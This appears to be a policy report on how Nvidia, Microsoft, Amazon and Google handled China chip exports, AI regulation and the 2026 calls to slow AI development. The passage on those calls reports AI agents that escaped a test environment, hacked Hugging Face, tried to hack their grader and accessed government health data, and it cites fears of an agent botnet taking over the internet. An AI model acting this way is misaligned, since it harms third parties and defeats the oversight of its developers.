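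Nvidia still sold very few H200s to China. A Commerce Department official told Congress in late February that the company had sold none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By then, Beijing was restricting purchases. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported that it had shipped only a fraction of the H200s its licences allowed, and that it could not pass any of the tariff on to customers.

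The table shows revenue from companies based in China and Hong Kong. The annual figures come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) and the last row from the July filing.

| Period | Revenue from customers based in China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
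| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | 7% |

These figures overstate Nvidia's AI chip sales in China because they count sales by where the buyer is headquartered. Chinese customers paid Nvidia $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, but the H200 and related data-centre products shipped to China brought in less than $0.9 billion. The rest must have come from other products or from goods delivered elsewhere.

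Nvidia kept growing after it lost most of the Chinese data-centre market. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming it would sell no data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Huang's case for selling chips to China

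Huang argues that America leads in AI partly because developers everywhere write software for American chips. Moving that software to another company's chips is expensive, so most developers stay. If the United States stops selling chips to China, he argues, Chinese developers will have to learn to use Huawei's, and Huawei will get the customers and money to improve them. China could then export its chips together with AI models designed to run on them. Huang often pointed out in 2025 that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the same case more bluntly that July, telling CNBC he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

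This is also an argument about rivalry with China, so Huang's wish to sell there does not prove that he was indifferent to who won. He may sincerely believe that selling chips is the best way to keep China dependent. But Nvidia described the sales that Huang said were in America's interest as good for its own business too, telling investors in its annual report that being shut out of China had helped competitors "build larger developer and customer ecosystems".

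The security case against Huang rests on China's shortage of computing power. Huawei's expected output for 2026 was a small fraction of Nvidia's, so any chips Nvidia sold to China would give Chinese laboratories what they lacked most. The Chinese armed forces might use the chips too. Buyers would also get the computing power at once, while the benefit Huang promises is slow and uncertain.

Beijing's response also counts against Huang's theory. Nvidia reports that the Chinese government encouraged companies to buy from Chinese suppliers and discouraged them from buying Nvidia's products, including chips designed to comply with American rules. If China is determined not to depend on American chips, allowing the sales won't make it dependent. Huang could reply that Beijing learned from the American bans not to rely on Nvidia, and he would probably be partly right. Built In's *A Guide to How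 America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* says the earlier limits led Chinese companies to expand their own chip research. But China had wanted its own chip industry for years before the bans.

Short-term profit does not fully explain Nvidia's position, because the company was short of supplies in 2026 and could probably have sold most of the same capacity to other customers. Its longer-term interest is stronger, because if Huawei supplied all of China, it might one day compete with Nvidia everywhere.

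Huang's warnings about China also tended to support whatever Nvidia was asking for. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China would win the AI race, and blamed Western regulation and China's cheaper energy. He softened the remark within hours. He used fear of China to argue against American rules while asking for permission to sell China more chips. The two requests are consistent if his theory of dependence is right, but few positions would have suited Nvidia better.

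### Huang's Senate testimony

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He had recently lost and regained his job after reports about his private life, so he had more reason than usual to stress his loyalty to the country.

Huang told the senators he believed that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) reports that Huang testified he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

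The senators asked mostly about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire, who favours tighter controls, recounts *The New York Times*'s reporting that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023. It had no customers at the time and $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies kept supplying Megaspeed.

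In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. This denies only that Nvidia knew of any diversion, and leaves open how hard the company had looked. He also described new compliance positions, a board committee and software to detect smuggling, but argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire complains that Huang would not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which is what the government most needs to know to judge the damage.

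The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that senators from both parties accused Huang of putting profits before national security. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The administration had already begun tightening controls on 16 November, when it started requiring licences for AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and barred Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips they were not allowed to buy. All five countries had been in the middle tier of the Diffusion rule that Trump rescinded.

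Huang still said the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but he did not ask the senators to let him sell more to China. He also said America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. A year earlier, Nvidia had fought a bill with much the same aim.

### Amazon and Microsoft against Nvidia

That bill was the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. It would have made chipmakers satisfy American demand before shipping advanced chips to countries under an arms embargo, including China. Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) says that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported it and that Google had taken no position.

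Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supported the GAIN AI Act, made a reasonable argument to Congress that chips made for China need the same scarce memory and packaging as chips made for Americans, so every shipment to China makes it harder for American companies to get what they need. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would restrict even older chips that posed no threat to national security. Brookings thought clean energy and skilled engineers would do more for the American lead.

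Worry about China could explain why Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill, but they also stood to gain from it. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* points out that it would have given them priority access to chips. According to investingLive (2025), it would also have let "trusted entities" export chips without a licence, making it easier for cloud companies to equip data centres abroad. Nvidia would have borne most of the cost. Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill that December.

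| Company | AI Diffusion rule | GAIN AI Act | Main commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed all of it | Opposed | Sells chips worldwide |
| Microsoft | Opposed the caps, supported the security standards | Supported | Buys chips, rents out computing power abroad |
| Amazon | None reported | Supported | Buys chips, rents out computing power abroad |
| Google | Objected to the burden on cloud companies | No position | Rents out computing power abroad, designs many of its own chips |

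Every known position in the table fits the company's commercial interest. Rivalry with China would also explain Microsoft's and Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act, but it explains Nvidia's position less well. None of the four publicly backed a limit on exports to China that would clearly have cost it a lot of money. Microsoft came closest, since the security standards it supported would have required extra work at its own data centres.

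### Huang, Amodei and the "doomers"

Huang became more combative about catastrophic risk after 2024, though his opinion of it had hardly changed. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything said by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and accused him of believing that AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. In a podcast interview the following month, Amodei called this an outrageous lie. He said he had never claimed that only his company could be trusted, and that he wanted safety rules that applied to everyone, including Anthropic.

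In January 2026 Huang complained on another podcast about "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster. He thought that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world, and that these stories might frighten investors away from the work that would make AI safer. He also suspected that chief executives who asked governments for more regulation were acting in their own companies' interests.

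Huang has a point about investment, since better safeguards cost money and a frightened industry might have less to spend on them. But investors did not look frightened. Nvidia's customers were spending more every quarter, and Huang told analysts in February 2026 that they could afford it because "compute is revenues" (Fortune, 2026). He was arguing that customers who buy more computing power will earn more from AI, which serves Nvidia's interests as the main seller of computing power.

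His suspicion of other chief executives also applies to himself. Stricter export controls would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors, and looser ones would let Nvidia sell more. Each man's opinions about AI's dangers and about exports matched his company's interest.

Nvidia and Anthropic did business despite their quarrel. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Two months later, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. This is some evidence that he meant it, because he was criticising a supplier and investor whose goodwill his company needed.

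### Investment, lobbying and campaign money

The business explanation does not depend only on China. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were spending far more on data centres in 2025 than in 2023, and would lose more if the public or the government turned against AI. Their annual reports give these figures for capital spending:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $32 billion | $53 billion | $91 billion |
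| Microsoft (years to June) | $28 billion | $44 billion | $65 billion |
| Amazon | $53 billion | $83 billion | About $130 billion |

Amazon's figures include warehouses. Microsoft's leave out some leased equipment, which is one reason its 2025 figure is below the $80 billion Smith announced. Together the three companies spent about two and a half times as much in 2025 as in 2023. In February 2026 Alphabet forecast 2026 spending of $175 billion to $185 billion, and Amazon forecast about $200 billion. Microsoft had said its spending would grow faster in the year to June 2026 than in the year before.

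Nvidia also had more to lose than before. By July 2026 it had promised to buy $279 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, and had $99 billion invested in other companies. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments on data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will rent. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would lose sales and might also have to pay some of its customers' bills.

The timing only partly fits the business explanation, however. Spending rose steadily from 2023, but the clearest changes in tone came in early 2025. Google then planned to spend more than twice as much in 2026 as it had planned for 2025. If more investment made executives more dismissive of risk, Sundar Pichai should have become less friendly to regulation, but in New Delhi in February 2026 he was slightly friendlier to it than he had been in Paris.

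Lobbying spending is limited evidence of why the companies' leaders changed their tone. InvestingLive reports that Nvidia spent $3.5 million on lobbying in 2025, up to mid-November. It had spent less than $1 million in all of 2024, so the increase shows that Washington had become important to it. But Nvidia took in $3.5 million about every nine minutes that year, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft had each been spending around $10 million a year or more since before the change in tone. They lobby on taxes, competition and government contracts as well as AI, and the totals do not show how much they spent opposing safety rules.

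Campaign money is even weaker evidence about the four companies. The best-known industry fund, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict state AI laws. Its first announced backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but none of these four companies. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

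### What the annual reports say about risk

Companies have to disclose serious risks in their annual reports, but not in speeches. If the leaders of these companies had come to think AI was safer, their lawyers might have cut back the reports' warnings about AI between 2023 and 2025.

In 2023 Microsoft warned investors that poor development or deployment of AI could harm individuals, customers or society. It repeated the warning in 2025, a few months after Smith had given the Senate written testimony that did not contain the word "safety". Alphabet also continued to warn investors that unintended uses of its AI could harm human rights, privacy and employment. Neither company mentioned extinction in these warnings in either year, even though several senior staff at the two companies had signed the extinction statement.

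This is modest evidence that the companies' assessment of ordinary AI risks had not improved as much as their speeches suggested. It is much weaker evidence about their assessment of catastrophic risks, and lawyers rarely delete a warning if keeping it does no harm.

Nvidia's filings are more useful as a guide to what the company wanted from the government. In its July 2026 filing, Nvidia told investors that free, downloadable ("open") AI models increased demand for its products, and that rules restricting its support for them could seriously harm its business. In November it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. The following month Huang told the Senate that these models were important to America's "freedom to innovate" and could help researchers make AI safer. Open models can help with safety research, but Huang did not mention that users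 can remove the models' safeguards.

### Where the business explanation fails

Commercial interest explains the companies' positions on exports better than fear of China does. It explains why Nvidia resisted controls that Amazon and Microsoft supported, and why Microsoft wanted to remove caps but keep security checks. Executives who mainly feared China could have reached some of these positions, but it is very unlikely that all of the positions would then also have suited their companies.

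Business interests explain much less well why executives talked less about catastrophe in 2025. These companies wanted to make money in 2023 too. Microsoft had just put billions of dollars into OpenAI, Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in its financial year to January 2024. Microsoft still proposed a licensing system in May 2023, and Pichai admitted that AI might destroy humanity.

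Defenders of the business explanation can answer that the companies' interests stayed the same while the best way to pursue them changed. Microsoft benefited from helping to design regulation when regulation looked likely, and from opposing it when it did not. But that answer needs the change of government to explain the timing, and it could have explained the opposite behaviour just as easily.

A financial stake in AI doesn't always stop people from warning about it, either. Hassabis's warnings became more urgent while Google was tripling its capital spending, and Anthropic warned of catastrophe while committing to enormous purchases of computing power. Nvidia's attitude to risk matches its commercial interest most closely, but its leaders had already dismissed the danger in 2023, so there was little change for its growing profits to explain.

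## How did the four companies answer the 2026 calls for a slowdown?

In September 2026 several leading AI developers said the industry should slow down. That month helps test the explanations for the four companies' change of tone, because the evidence of danger had become more worrying while Trump was still president and China was still the main foreign rival.

### What led to the calls

In mid-2026, AI models entered outside computer systems without permission during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, the open-model site that Nvidia later agreed to buy. Nobody was hurt. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) gives a short account of the hack. In June, an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government website and accessed health insurance data, which went unnoticed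 until OpenAI discovered it in September.

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), it had 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research while companies were under intense pressure to compete. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, a smaller request than a slowdown itself.

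### Amodei's proposal

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him, because the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

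He proposed three steps:

- each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety work;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult;
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

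Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei did not want to stop training models. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

Supporters of an American lead over China had argued that the United States could use some of that lead to work on safety, and Amodei was now proposing to do so. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but also that Chinese projects would overtake democracies that slowed down by more than their lead. In May, Anthropic had put that lead at several months or more. If it was much shorter than a year, American companies would have needed tighter chip controls or China's cooperation to get the time he wanted.

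### Google's answer came from Hassabis

Berkowitz wrote that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. He meant Anthropic, OpenAI, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind. Only Google DeepMind belongs to one of the four companies in this report.

Google DeepMind's endorsement of the slowdown was a post by Demis Hassabis, who no longer ran the laboratory. He wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through. Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic, but Hassabis made no such promise for Google. Berkowitz also quotes nothing from Sundar Pichai, so it is safer to attribute the endorsement to Hassabis than to Google.

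*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) links to 14 July coverage of Hassabis's plan for a standards body. The Hugging Face incident made the news a week later, so it can't have been what first persuaded him.

Google might also have benefited from a slowdown. It had promised its Gemini 3.5 Pro model for June but had not released it by late September, according to *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026). Bloomberg reported that the model's coding had fallen short of Google's goals. But Pichai had already told investors that summer about Gemini 4 and "our most ambitious pre-training run yet", which suggests that Google didn't want to slow down.

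### Microsoft welcomed pacing, with a condition

Satya Nadella had answered by the evening of 13 September. He wrote that AI was "not worth pursuing" if it did not help humanity and stay under human control, Huamani reports. He welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. But he insisted that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and should include academics and many countries.

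This was stronger than anything Nadella said about extreme risk in 2023, though he had been stressing human control since then. He did not say that Microsoft would delay a model.

The next day Microsoft published a 37-page code of conduct for its own models and asked for public comment. Mustafa Suleyman agreed with the aim of developing advanced AI safely, but complained that Anthropic treated its model Claude too much like a person, which he thought made AI more dangerous. His complaint is both a serious safety argument and a criticism of a competitor's product.

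Microsoft sounded friendlier to regulation too, at least in Europe. Samer Abu-Ltaif, who runs its business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a London audience that regulation was "definitely a prerequisite" for responsible innovation (Forsdick, 2026, *Our industry sees the risks and is concerned*). He also worried about conflicting national rules and said that fear sometimes drove regulators. He did not ask for the licences that Brad Smith had proposed in 2023 and opposed in 2025.

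### The open-weights letter

Nadella's complaint about "a handful of entities" resembles an argument Microsoft had made in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter it organised in defence of models that anyone can download. The letter is dated 24 July, and Willison reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. He thinks it was meant to discourage the government from restricting such models on safety grounds.

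The signers presented openness as a form of safety. They argued that closed models could fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates "single points of failure". With open models, many researchers can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

They had a point about independent scrutiny, and the summer's incidents supported it because they involved closed models. But the passages Willison quotes don't address the opposite danger, that users can remove an open model's safeguards. Open models would also make a slowdown harder to enforce, because outside evaluators at a laboratory can't control what people do with a model they've downloaded.

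The letter's title put American leadership first, but its signers also defended distillation, the technique that Anthropic had blamed for much of China's ability to keep up. The signers distinguished legitimate uses from misappropriation, but companies mainly concerned with staying ahead of China would probably have said more about preventing misappropriation. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, while denying that it had ever wanted to ban open models.

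The letter also suited its signers' businesses. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run open models, and Nvidia sells the chips inside those computers.

### Huang wanted to go faster

On 14 September Trump phoned Jensen Huang while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and the president called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only benefit China. According to TechCrunch, Huang told him that they would not let a slowdown happen.

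The following day, at another conference, Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He said companies should hold back products until they knew the products were safe, instead of begging the government to intervene. Huamani quotes his reason: "The market forces are already there — we don't need any new laws".

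Market forces give a company a reason not to sell a product that harms its customers, but Huang's argument is much weaker for models that cause damage before anyone buys them. The victim of the Hugging Face attack was another company, and the attack happened during a test, so holding back the release would not have prevented it.

Huang again dismissed extreme risk, but his opposition to any new law was a harder position than Nvidia took before the Senate in 2023.

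Nvidia had a reason to oppose a slowdown, since laboratories that trained fewer large models might buy fewer chips. But a slowdown would not necessarily reduce Nvidia's sales, because Amodei wanted training to continue and safety research also uses a lot of computing power.

### Amazon and the middle position

Amazon said nothing publicly until 17 September. A spokesperson then told Reuters, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety", and said that companies should release models when they are ready and safe. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) notes that Amazon did not call for a slowdown.

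Amazon's rule about releases was similar to Huang's, but the spokesperson also saw risks if the industry did not act together, and expected the industry to work with the government on safeguards. 李 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years. Amazon therefore had a large stake in both Anthropic's success and its continued demand for computing power.

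Amazon had reportedly acted on an AI danger before September. In June, Andy Jassy reportedly told government officials that researchers had got information useful for cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The government then ordered Anthropic to shut down two models, according to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026). If the report is accurate, Jassy risked hurting a company in which Amazon had invested billions, which is better evidence that he took cyberattacks seriously than any of his speeches would be.

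Jassy returned to the subject in a podcast interview in October. In the Chinese version, 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), he said it was better to focus on cybersecurity, the most urgent threat, than only on stranger scenarios such as AI destroying humanity. He also said Amazon would invest $220 billion that year and still could not meet demand.

In the same interview, Jassy argued that the country had to keep building data centres because China would otherwise take the lead and set the rules, as 华尔街见闻 reports in *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). He was using the usual competitiveness argument to defend Amazon's biggest investment. In November, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to deploy AI boldly, according to Moore's *Get the foundation right* (2026).

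### After the "hoax" remark

Over the following two weeks, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president, and on 29 September he promised that he would "never stifle" the technology. Huang, Pichai, Nadella and Jeff Bezos had lunch with him at the White House that day, along with Amodei and others, and Huang sat directly to Trump's right.

Trump said afterwards that he and a large group of AI leaders had signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of the technology, and that companies understood they had to "self-police". *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that no details were immediately available. External reviews sound a little like Amodei's evaluators, but an executive could agree to them without agreeing to slow down. In 2023, the four companies had made a similar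 voluntary promise to the Biden White House to test their models.

Neither Hassabis nor Nadella appears to have withdrawn his support after Trump's remark. Abu-Ltaif's comments, which Fortune published 11 days later, also suggest that Microsoft had not dropped the subject. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. But the four companies did little to slow their schedules, and by early December none appears to have publicly promised to delay a frontier model.

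| Company | Main speaker | Slower development | Outside checks | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hassabis | Endorsed Amodei's direction | Wanted a standards body to test models | Wanted tests to become mandatory (July plan) |
| Microsoft | Nadella | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" | Liked embedded evaluators | Supported by its regional president |
| Amazon | A spokesperson | Did not call for it | Wanted rigorous testing, without saying by whom | Expected safeguards worked out with government |
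| Nvidia | Huang | Opposed | None reported | Opposed |

### What the split says about the explanations

New evidence clearly mattered to Amodei, who named the findings that had changed his mind. It may have mattered to Nadella too, since he had not spoken about pacing in this way before. But Nadella posted after the heads of three rival companies did, and he may have been following them. One of the three was OpenAI, in which Microsoft had a large investment. Huang had seen the same news and reached the opposite conclusion, so evidence alone can't explain how the companies responded.

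Huang fits the simplest political explanation, that executives repeat whatever the president wants to hear, but Hassabis and Nadella do not. Trump gave executives reason not to sound cautious, but politics outside the White House had changed, and Congress now gave them reason to. When Berkowitz wrote, the midterm elections were 51 days away and lawmakers were begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

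Fear of China is a weak explanation for the differences. Amodei was among the most worried about China and still wanted to slow down as far as the American lead allowed. Huang's reported arguments at the second conference were about markets and regulation. Jassy did bring up China, but to defend data centres.

Business interest as an explanation fits Nvidia and Amazon best, but critics also applied it to supporters of a slowdown. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, saw "self-interest" in leading companies asking everyone else to slow down while they kept their advantage. The French developer Mistral accused these companies of using fear to strengthen their position. The investor Michael Burry thought warnings worked as hype before companies sold shares to the public. Olson (2026) concluded in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trusted the industry or the safety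 advocates from inside it.

Amodei gave these critics some support by promising that developers would keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. But their theory does not fit Google well. Google's best model was behind, so a slowdown would have helped it catch up rather than protect a lead. If a company's support looks selfish whether it is ahead or behind, that support is little evidence of its motives, and accepting a disadvantage would be better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had at least promised to let evaluators in, while Hassabis and Nadella had only praised the idea or the plan that contained it.

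The leaders' responses mostly fit the explanation that little had really changed. Hassabis and Suleyman had been warning about loss of control for years, Hassabis had been open to a joint pause since January, and Huang had never been worried. Nadella is the main exception, because his support for pacing was new.
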